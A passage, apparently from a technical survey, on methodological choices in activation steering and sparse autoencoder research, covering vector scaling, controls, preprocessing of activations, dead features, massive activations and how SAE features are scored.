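where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Raj instead divides the length of the push by the average length of the stream at that layer. The two versions can differ a lot when there are massive activations. Suppose one token in 100 has length 10,000 and the rest have length 100. The average is 199, so a push of "10%" is really 20% of an ordinary token's length. With separate scaling it would be 10% everywhere, but the push at the one extreme token would have length 1,000.

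Unscaled steering strengths can contribute to a false trend across model sizes. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. With raw vectors, one fixed α and a fixed layer, the effect grew steadily with model size and looked like an emergent ability. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length, depending on the model. After they scaled the vectors and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the effect was still positive for every model. Its estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which includes zero but also allows for a moderate increase.

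The units alone didn't create the trend. The percentages rose and fell irregularly with model size, and changing the metric or the way of choosing the layer and strength also removed it. Scaling the pushes but fixing the layer and strength by hand falsely suggested a decline with model size. The share of concepts that passed all checks was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% from the smallest model to the largest. With separately chosen settings, it was 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

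### The tokens that receive the push

Researchers choose the layer for steering in much the same ways as for a probe, but they also have to choose where in the text to add the vector. Jorgensen and colleagues add it only at the final token. Raj adds it from the start of the model's answer. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead set SAE features to fixed values at every token, including BOS. The same α can therefore be applied at one token or at hundreds.

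*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared two of these options in Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. Steering at all tokens raised honesty and compassion scores to peaks of about 80. With steering at only the response tokens, honesty peaked at about 50 and compassion at about 65. According to the paper, the scores differ because steering the prompt tokens weakens the harmful instructions before the model starts to answer. If so, the difference could be smaller for ordinary prompts.

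### How reliably steering works

Early studies mostly reported average effects, which can hide many failures. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets with a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 model. They varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed for each question. On several datasets, it changed in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. Some vectors also worked better when the desired answer had a particular label, "A" or "B", even though the examples were balanced.

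Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 datasets, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. About a third of the test examples moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They kept the model, layer and multiplier fixed and compared seven kinds of prompt for building the vector, with and without instructions, worked examples or an answer. The dataset affected the results more than the prompt did, and no kind of prompt was clearly best, even though vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

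This suggests that much of the unreliability comes from the concept. Steering worked better for datasets in which the differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that vectors for such datasets need fewer examples to reach a stable direction. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), which covered 20 concepts in three models, the question asked accounted for an average of 42% of the variation in a concept's direction. If "honest" points one way for questions about geography and another way for questions about feelings, a single vector will fit one of them badly, whatever its strength.

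Preprocessing can still account for part of the differences between datasets. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues used the same multipliers across datasets without first scaling the vectors to a common length, so datasets with longer vectors were steered more strongly. That could explain some differences in the size of the effect, but it is less likely to explain why some examples moved the wrong way. The choice of text and tokens used to build the vector more than doubled the average success rate in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Braun and colleagues may have found little difference between their seven prompt types because all of them used activations from the answer token or the one just before it. None averaged over a long answer, which was the weakest choice in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

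Multiple-choice results also don't guarantee control over longer answers. Raj tested seven behaviors in four models. On new multiple-choice questions, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, almost the same as the 0.125 on the data used to choose the settings. In free responses, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. But steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

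*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison with other methods, is less favorable. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. The average was 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt, 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.165 for SAE features.

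Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAE features selected with labeled data can come close to one of the fine-tuning baselines, though prompting still did better. They also object that *AxBench* used the same strength for all features, but *AxBench* describes choosing it "independently for every concept". Their improvement therefore probably comes from other changes, such as how they selected the features. The misunderstanding shows that descriptions of steering strength are easy to misread. *AxBench* reports a "steering factor", and α is that factor times the concept's largest activation on another dataset.

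### Random vectors and other controls

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes. A common control is therefore to add random vectors of the same length and check that they have less effect. If they do, the steering vector's length alone doesn't explain its effect, but the control rules out little else. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and the steering vector is typically around 1/√5,000, or 0.014, so the control compares the steering vector only with directions nearly orthogonal to it.

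Vectors of equal length can also disrupt the model to different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead adjusted each vector's strength until it changed next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. In Qwen3-14B, it then compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, which had an effect of 4.23, with 320 vectors of each of three kinds.

| Control | Effect at the 95th percentile | Vectors that beat the real one |
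|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the activations | 3.84 | 0 |
| The same examples, with the sign of each difference flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

The vector passed the first two comparisons of average effects but failed the third at the strict threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance. The third comparison used control vectors made by flipping some of the differences. If all the differences pointed in exactly the same direction, each control would point in either the same direction as the real vector or the opposite one, so the more consistent a concept is, the more its controls resemble the real vector. A quarter of the controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. Their success is therefore weak evidence that an unrelated direction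 would work equally well.

Researchers should look at the whole distribution of control effects. Flipped vectors point in the real vector's direction about as often as against it, so their average effect will be near zero even when many of them steer strongly. Raj found average effects near zero for all three kinds of control at 109 settings. For flipped vectors, this average is much less informative than how often individual ones matched the real vector.

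A second control measures damage to the model's other abilities. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that steering's effect on the concept peaks at low to intermediate strengths, then falls as the output degrades. Raj chose strengths that lowered scores on three standard benchmarks by at most 3 percentage points, allowing for statistical uncertainty. At those strengths, perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, still rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on math problems, which were not among the three benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average, although most of the individual declines were not statistically clear.

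Researchers also need to choose the strength on data they don't use for the final score, for the same reason as with a probe's layer. *AxBench* used half of the instructions to pick the strength and the other half for scoring. Ye and colleagues report the best score in their search, so their success rates show what each source could achieve rather than what a user should expect. A strength that works in one model may not work in another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), one method needed values of α over 20 times smaller in a Llama model than in two other models. That study also excluded prompts for which the unsteered model already showed the concept, since its presence there couldn't be attributed to steering.

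### Anthropic's emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe many of these choices in detail in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onward. They then subtracted the average over all emotions, so the "happy" vector represents what distinguishes happiness from other emotions rather than from neutral text. Finally, they removed the main directions of variation in neutral transcripts, which together cover 50% of the variance, and they report that their qualitative findings also hold without this step.

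In one experiment, researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into ratings. They added emotion vectors at the tokens describing half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5 relative to the average norm of the residual stream. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The researchers applied the vectors across the "middle layers". The total strength depends heavily on how many layers that includes, because if each of ten layers received the vector at full strength, the total would be ten times that of a single layer.

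Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B without access to the original code. Hong described the model as the only intentional difference, but steered only layer 21, at the same relative strength. The vectors again predicted which activities the model preferred, but steering had the opposite effect, with only 3 of 35 emotions moving the ratings in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to Llama's safety training, but that can't be the full explanation, because an earlier, smaller run on the same model had the expected sign for all 10 emotions tested. Steering several middle layers of Llama would show whether the number of layers explains the reversal.

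## Preparing activations to train a sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns thousands of directions from unlabeled activations, whereas researchers build a steering vector from chosen examples. How researchers prepare the activations affects which directions the SAE learns.

Image researchers knew that preprocessing could change the learned features long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) learned 256 patterns from 400,000 small patches of photographs, so that a sum of a few patterns approximated each patch. They got both broad, smooth patterns and sharp local edges when they only subtracted each patch's average brightness, but only the edge-like patterns when they whitened the patches, because whitening amplifies fine detail. They noted that "the literature is not clear about which pre-processing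 step should be applied".

Two studies from 2026 each trace a failure in SAEs to preprocessing. In one, many features never activate. In the other, the features that seem most important change from one training run to the next.

### Features that can never activate

A common type of SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here h is the activation, each row of W_enc holds one feature's encoder weights, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. TopK keeps the k largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. The vector b is the centering bias, which the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. The encoder initially receives raw activations if b starts at zero, and centered activations if b starts at the mean activation μ.

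Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show why the starting value matters. With b at zero, a feature with encoder weights w receives the input

w·h = w·μ + w·(h − μ)

Part of each activation is the same for every token, and only the rest depends on the text. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets +10 from it on every token, so its input is almost always positive. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never activates. Researchers call such a feature dead. It receives no gradient, so training can't adjust its encoder weights directly.

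How many features start out dead depends on γ, the ratio of the mean's size to the spread:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For random encoder weights of length 1 in d dimensions, the constant part w·μ varies between features with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The part that depends on the text has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Among 100,000 activations, the largest value of that part will be about 4.26 standard deviations above zero. A feature is therefore dead if its constant part is below −4.26‖σ‖/√d, which happens with probability

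P(dead) = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For γ = 0.8, this is about 5 in 100 million. For γ = 8 it is 30%, and for γ = 15 it is 39%.

The formula can't exceed 50%, because half of all random features have a positive constant part. But 98% of features in an SAE for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, were dead before training. The difference comes from the TopK step. When the mean is large, the same few features have the largest inputs on every token, so features with smaller positive inputs never make the top k. If an SAE keeps 64 of 8,192 features and γ is above about 3, the probability that a feature is dead is approximately Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ), where 2.42 is the cutoff for the top 64 in standard deviations. This gives 97% for γ = 8, roughly the value in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, and 98% for γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3.

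Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of dead features in 454 model-layer pairs from language, vision, protein and DNA models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features whose input is never positive and 0.89 for features that never make the top k. In some layers of ESM3, the formula overestimates the share of features whose input is never positive, because the text-dependent part can reach 8 standard deviations instead of 4.26 and activate features that the formula counts as dead.

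Centering the activations tests the cause more directly. It cut the share of initially dead features from 83% to near zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3.

Even measuring γ requires a preprocessing choice. Simon and colleagues first normalize each token's vector, because a vector's length doesn't affect which features rank highest on that token. When they skipped this step for the vision model DINOv3-7B, the correlation between γ and dead features across its layers was −0.61, so layers with lower γ tended to have more dead features. In GPT-2, normalizing multiplied γ by 2.5 in the median layer.

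### Why training doesn't solve the problem

In principle, b can learn the mean during training, but it does so slowly when γ is high. In experiments on synthetic data, b had learned about 90% of the mean after 2 million steps with γ around 20, but only 50–70% with γ of 30 or more. In three real models with high γ, including AlphaFold3, it had learned less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps. The active features learn the mean much faster than b does, which leaves little error to move b toward the mean.

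The scale of the activations matters for how many dead features recover during training, although it doesn't affect γ. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have γ near 15, and both started with about 98% of features dead. But the mean activation has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. Dividing all activations by a constant before training would therefore probably change how many features recover, unless the researcher also adjusted the learning rate.

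Many SAE developers add an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In the middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with the auxiliary loss. With centering, almost none were dead. A centered SAE with 2,048 features also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentered one with 8,192 features (73).

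Centering matters less for many language models. In GPT-2's middle layer, γ is below 1, and Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs without dead features on every language model where they ran full training. This may be why developers have treated centering as optional. Anthropic initialized b to the mean in an early SAE study but not in later ones. OpenAI centered its activations and said only that this helps training.

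### The mean can be the wrong center

A few tokens with extremely long activation vectors can pull the mean far from most activations. This made little difference in 15 of the 19 models that Simon and colleagues studied. In the other four, they got much better results with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, than with the mean. The table shows the share of features that were dead before training, in the layer of each model where the two centers differed most.

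| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than not centering at all. If a paper reports only "centered activations", readers can't tell whether almost none of the SAE's features were dead at the start or nine out of ten were.

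Neither center helped enough in Evo1, a DNA model, where 73% of features were still dead after centering. Four of its 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance, so features that don't point along them are rarely among the top k. Standardizing each dimension only reduced the share of dead features to 49%, because the dimensions remained correlated. Whitening, which also removes these correlations, reduced it to zero. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening only when variance is this concentrated after normalizing each token, and centering otherwise.

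### Important features that change with every run

In language models, massive activations can concentrate the variance even more. In a middle layer of GPT-2, they put 97% of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan show that TopK SAEs reconstruct this direction from different features in each training run.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct the vector (12, 0, 0). It could use one feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 12. It could also use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with strength 10:

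(6, 8, 0) + (6, −8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

Another training run might find (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). All three solutions are exact, and TopK limits only the number of active features, so the training objective doesn't favor any of them. The features from the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.36.

The example also shows why such features look important. Removing one of the pair leaves (6, −8, 0). The error includes 8 units in a direction absent from the original vector, because the removed feature no longer cancels them. Delisle and Tan tested this in GPT-2 by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the leading direction. This did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

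One study trained several SAEs for each model, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. It ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when each one was set to zero, and counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, runs shared on average 47% of all features but only 5.5% of the 50 highest-ranked features.

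The ablation method affected these numbers. In GPT-2, replacing a feature's nonzero strengths with other nonzero strengths of the same feature, instead of with zeros, raised sharing among the top 50 to 83%. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised it only from 6% to 27.5%. Leaving the first position out of the loss used for the ranking also raised sharing in GPT-2, from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining.

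SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of strengths, as in the standard version, mostly avoid the problem. In the example, the single feature has a total strength of 12 and each pair has 20, so the penalty favors the single feature. These SAEs shared 95–100% of their top 50 features in every model. Adding such a penalty to TopK training in GPT-2 raised sharing from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. But the right penalty depends on the training setup. In another GPT-2 experiment, which also limited the size of gradients, the same penalty left 0.05 features active per token on average.

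### What explained variance can hide

The leading direction also distorts the most common measure of SAE quality, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Let w₁ be the share of variance along the leading direction (a single number, unlike the encoder weights w above). Errors along that direction and outside it add up:

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_leading + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest

If the SAE reconstructs the leading direction almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero, and so

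FVU_rest / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In GPT-2, the leading direction accounts for 96.85% of the variance (w₁ = 0.9685), which gives a factor of 1/0.0315, or 31.7. The SAEs' total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.0044, so a paper could accurately report that they explain 99.6% of the variance. But the formula predicts that they miss 14% of the variance outside the leading direction, and Delisle and Tan measured 14.1%.

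Qwen-2.5-7B is the most extreme case. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the leading direction, so the overall figure understates the error there by a factor of about 890. Most of the information about a text's content should lie outside the leading direction, which mainly reflects which tokens have massive activations.

### Taking the leading direction out

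Delisle and Tan propose a method they call a bypass, which removes the leading direction from the centered activations, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the removed part back to each reconstruction. For existing SAEs, they propose a simpler filter that excludes from the importance ranking any feature that points even slightly along the leading direction (a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01). The table shows the share of features that recur in another run.

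| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 with the filter | Top 50 with the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |

The bypass also reduced the error outside the leading direction, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by no more than 5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.065 with the bypass and by 0.115 without it.

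The filter removes only 0.7–3.9% of the active features from the ranking and doesn't require retraining the SAE, but it can't improve the reconstruction because it leaves the SAE unchanged. The bypass requires a new SAE, and its reconstructions use one extra number per token. When Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing one fewer feature, the bypass kept 75% of its gain in reconstruction in GPT-2 and 99% in Qwen. The bypass also made automated descriptions of the top features less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but more accurate in five other models. The part it removes has no features, so the bypass would be a poor choice for studying attention sinks.

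Neither repair makes SAEs reproducible in general. With the bypass, runs still shared only 44–68% of all their features. The repairs are unnecessary where no single direction dominates. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the leading direction accounted for 11% of the variance, and two runs shared 96% of their top 50 features without repair.

### Unit-norm scaling, norm filtering and whitening

Researchers more often deal with extreme activations by scaling every vector to length 1, dropping the longest vectors from the training data, or whitening the activations. Delisle and Tan compared these three methods with ordinary centering and with the bypass. They undid each transform before measuring the error against the original activations. The table shows how much of the variance outside the leading direction the SAEs failed to reconstruct. "Ordinary tokens" excludes vectors more than ten times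 the median length.

| Preparation | GPT-2, all tokens | GPT-2, ordinary tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B, all tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 13.7% | 13.6% | 32.3% | 27.8% |
| Unit-norm scaling | 13.8% | not reported | 47.4% | not reported |
| Norm filtering | 7,687% | 13.4% | 25,329% | 34.3% |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 13.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| Bypass, same number of coefficients | 13.4% | 13.4% | 20.2% | 23.6% |

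**Unit-norm scaling** made no difference in GPT-2 and did harm in Qwen, probably because restoring the original lengths magnifies the errors on very long vectors. The version in the table also subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates. Scaling is not a substitute for centering. In ESM3, a similar normalization left about 20% of features dead. Mairal and colleagues describe another risk in image work, where a patch of clear sky contains little but noise after centering, and scaling it to length 1 amplifies that noise. They suggest dividing any vector shorter than a set minimum by that minimum instead of by its own length.

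**Norm filtering** produced an SAE that was slightly better than the standard one on GPT-2's ordinary tokens but useless on the rest, where its error was 7,687%, or 77 times the variance it was supposed to explain. Its training data contained no massive activations, and it made large errors in other directions when reconstructing them. GPT-2's loss was 5.32 when the filtered SAE's reconstructions replaced all activations, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. Filtering is therefore safe only if users apply the same filter.

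Whitening and the bypass gave almost the same results, probably because of the constant ε that Delisle and Tan added to the variances. They set ε to 0.0001 times the largest variance, which in Qwen is so large that ε is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions. Whitening therefore left the variances far from equal, with the leading direction near 1 and the average other direction at about 0.003. It mainly shrank the leading direction, much as the bypass removes it. A much smaller ε would have come closer to full whitening and might have given a different SAE.

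Whitening also changes the SAE's training objective by giving more weight to errors in low-variance directions. In Qwen, error outside the leading direction fell, but total error rose to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which directions contain the structure researchers want to study. Simon and colleagues point out that high-variance directions may contain more of it, but they also cite earlier work in which whitening improved the quality of SAE features.

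### The missing cutoff in Qwen Scope

When Alibaba's Qwen team trained a large public set of SAEs covering every layer of seven Qwen models, it removed activations with extremely large norms to stabilize training. The team's report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), says these activations occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. It gives the weight of the auxiliary loss against dead features, 1/32, but not the norm cutoff. Outsiders can't work out the cutoff by repeating the process because the training data came from the company's own collection.

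Delisle and Tan therefore had to guess. They evaluated six of these SAEs, from three layers of Qwen3-8B, first on all tokens except padding and then again after removing activations with norms more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. The table shows results for the SAEs with 50 active features.

| Layer | Activations included | Total variance missed | Missed outside the leading direction | Ratio |
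|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 102% | 17,843% | 175 |
| 7 | Up to 5, 10 or 20 times the median | 24.0% | 24.7% | 1.03 |
| 18 | All | 22.5% | 2,077% | 92 |
| 18 | Up to 5, 10 or 20 times the median | 32.9% | 33.7% | 1.02 |
| 30 | All, or up to 20 times the median | 7.4% | 29.5% | 4.0 |
| 30 | Up to 5 or 10 times the median | 28.4% | 30.8% | 1.09 |

For the four SAEs from layers 7 and 18, the ratio was between 92 and 220 on all activations and about 1.03 after filtering, which removed only about 0.8% of the activations.

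The ratios of 92 to 220 mostly reflect activations that the developers had excluded from training, as with Gemma Scope at position 0, so they don't mean that these SAEs are bad at representing ordinary text. But a user who doesn't know about the filter, or applies a different one, can get a very misleading score. At layer 7, the SAE seems to explain none of the variance without the filter and 76% with it. At layer 18, filtering instead lowers explained variance from 77% to 67%, because it removes a large component that the SAE reconstructs fairly well.

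The unreported cutoff makes no difference at layers 7 and 18, where all three guesses removed the same activations, but it does at layer 30. There, the same SAE explains 93% of the variance with a cutoff of 20 times the median, which removes nothing, and 72% with a cutoff of 10 times the median. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't say which cutoff is closer to the one used in training.

Anyone who replaces whole activations with reconstructions needs to know which tokens to skip, though steering with a feature's direction doesn't depend on the cutoff.

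### One dictionary, two scores

Even on the same tokens, an SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) depends on whether researchers compute it on normalized or original activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 subtract the average of each vector's own coordinates and scale the vector to a fixed length before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the leading direction was 1.03 times the total FVU for the normalized vectors, but 10.9 times the total after they converted the reconstructions back to the original activation space.

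Restoring the vectors' original lengths changes how much each token counts, but not the features or their strengths. If one token's vector was originally 30 times as long as the others, its squared error and its contribution to the variance are multiplied by 900. A few such tokens can create a dominant direction that didn't exist among the normalized vectors.

The normalized score better reflects what GPT-2's next module receives, since that module also reads a normalized vector. The score in the original space describes the residual stream itself. Either can be the right one to report, but comparing one SAE's normalized score with another's original-space score may rank the SAEs by their preprocessing rather than their features.

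## Scoring the features of a sparse autoencoder

Reconstruction error measures how well an SAE works as a whole. To judge a single feature, researchers ablate it and see how much the model's output changes, or they ask a language model to describe it and test how well the description predicts its activations. Both scores depend on which text the researcher uses.

### The token where a feature is strongest

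Suppose a feature has direction d and strength a at some token. A researcher ablates the feature there by replacing the activation h with h − a·d, then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Researchers commonly measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more.

Researchers usually measure the effect of ablating a feature at the token where the feature is strongest, so two SAEs can give a feature different scores even if ablating it has the same effect at every token in both. Suppose ablating a feature has an effect of 5 at one token and 1 at another in both SAEs. If the feature is strongest at the first token in one SAE and at the second token in the other, its scores will be 5 and 1.

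Noël checked how often this happens in six Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The median feature was active at 31 to 367 tokens, depending on the SAE, so there were many candidates for its strongest token. Released SAEs number their features differently, so Noël matched features by the similarity of their directions. Across the 15 pairs of SAEs, matched features were strongest at the same token only 30% to 48% of the time. Even when their directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, they agreed only about 60% of the time.

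### Six SAEs from the same starting point

The released SAEs differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much the choice of token contributes to differences in scores. Noël therefore trained six SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and six for Gemma-3-1B. Within each set, all six had the same initial weights, so that a given feature number meant the same thing in each. One SAE served as the reference, and each of the others changed one setting:

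- a learning rate ten times lower
- 41 active features per token instead of 82
- a different order of training text
- feature directions held close to their random starting values, loosely in one SAE and more tightly in another

Any two of these SAEs agreed on the strongest token for 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random among the tokens where a feature was active would have given 3.5% agreement in Gemma-2-2B, so agreement was well above chance but still rare. Agreement fell with more text, because there were more tokens to choose from. In Gemma-2-2B, it dropped from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536.

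Noël then scored the same features twice, first at each SAE's own strongest tokens and then at tokens shared by all six SAEs. The comparison concerns the interaction between feature and SAE, which is one part of the variance in the scores. This interaction is large when some features score high in one SAE and low in another, beyond any general difference between the SAEs. Readers would normally take a large interaction to mean that different features matter in different SAEs.

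Using shared tokens cut this share of the variance from 7.6% to 0.0% (too small to distinguish from zero) in Gemma-2-2B and from 11.9% to 2.4% in Gemma-3-1B. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens.

The rule for picking the shared tokens is also a preprocessing choice. Noël's main rule favors tokens where even the weakest of the six activations is high, and the SAEs may agree unusually well there. A second rule started from every SAE's strongest tokens and kept those where the feature was active in all six SAEs. The share was still 0.0% in Gemma-2-2B but rose to 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B, so about half of the improvement in Gemma-3-1B remained.

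In an earlier version of the paper, Noël measured each SAE only at its own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of a feature. Noël withdrew that conclusion after repeating the measurement at shared tokens.

Using the same tokens makes scores comparable across SAEs, but a score from one token may still be a poor measure of a feature. In an earlier analysis of 200 features in Gemma-2-2B, 67% of the variance in scores came from measuring the same feature in the same SAE at different tokens, and only 17% came from differences between features. Noël could not predict which tokens would give large effects. A token's position in the text and the feature's strength there explained almost none of the variation, so averaging over many shared tokens is safer than trying to choose the best one.

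The evidence for shared tokens has limits. Both models belong to the Gemma family, and Noël trained the SAEs on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope. The comparison covers only features that were active at a common token in all six SAEs (55% of those tested in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B). The excluded features varied more in where they were strongest, so the choice of token may matter more for them. The strongest tokens also differ in the released full-scale SAEs, but those SAEs don't share initial weights, so they can't show how much shared tokens would help. None of the five published papers that Noël checked reported a general rule for choosing the token.

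### Dividing by the size of the intervention

Ablating a strong feature changes the activation more than ablating a weak one. Suppose ablating feature A subtracts a vector of length 4 and has an effect of 0.10, while ablating feature B subtracts a vector of length 12 and has an effect of 0.15. B has the larger effect, but A has twice the effect per unit of length (0.025 compared with 0.0125).

This choice reversed a result in Noël's data. Noël compared the 10% of a trained SAE's features that were active least often with features of similar frequency in an untrained SAE. The table gives the median ratio of a trained feature's effect to an untrained feature's, over all possible pairs.

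| Score | Ratio, trained to untrained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence divided by the length of the removed vector | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

The 40 trained features mattered less than the 35 random, untrained ones by the first score and more by the second. Both differences are statistically significant.

Noël recommends the second score, but the two measure different things. The undivided score measures how much the output would change if the feature were removed, while the divided score measures how sensitive the output is to a change of a given length in the feature's direction. A researcher who wants to know what the model relies on in ordinary text has good reason to use the undivided score.

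Dividing by length doesn't fully correct for size. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the removed vector's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the divergence and doubles the divided score. A full correction would probably have favored the trained features even more in Noël's comparison, since dividing by length once had already raised their ratio.

The number of active features also affects these scores. When an SAE uses 41 features per token instead of 82, each one accounts for more of the activation, so removing it has a larger effect. Noël compared SAEs whose directions could train freely with the two whose directions stayed near their starting values. Removing features from the freely trained SAEs had between 1.007 and 2.297 times as much effect, but the highest ratio fell to 1.623 when the 41-feature SAE was excluded. A researcher comparing two published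 SAEs with different sparsity could mistake the effect of sparsity for a difference in quality.

### Letting language models describe features

Ablation shows whether a feature matters but not what it represents. To describe thousands of features, researchers show a language model passages where each feature is active and ask for a short description. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. If the predictions are good, the feature counts as interpretable.

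van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much such scores depend on the procedure. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They compared four metrics:

- **Simulation** asks the scorer how strongly the feature will be active and correlates the answers with the real activations. A score of 0 is chance.
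- **Detection** asks the scorer which passages activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance.
- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in a passage and asks whether they are the ones that fit the description.
- **Purity** measures whether the feature is stronger on passages that fit the description than on those that don't.

They then varied one part of the procedure at a time. The text came from the Pile (the SAEs' training data), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code. They drew 10 passages at random from the 100 where a feature was strongest, and repeated this five times. The descriptions came from Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, and each had three paraphrases. They also compared three SAE architectures. The table shows the percentage of the variation in scores that came from each source, leaving out stable differences between features.

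| Model | Metric | Text | Sampled passages | Describing model | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
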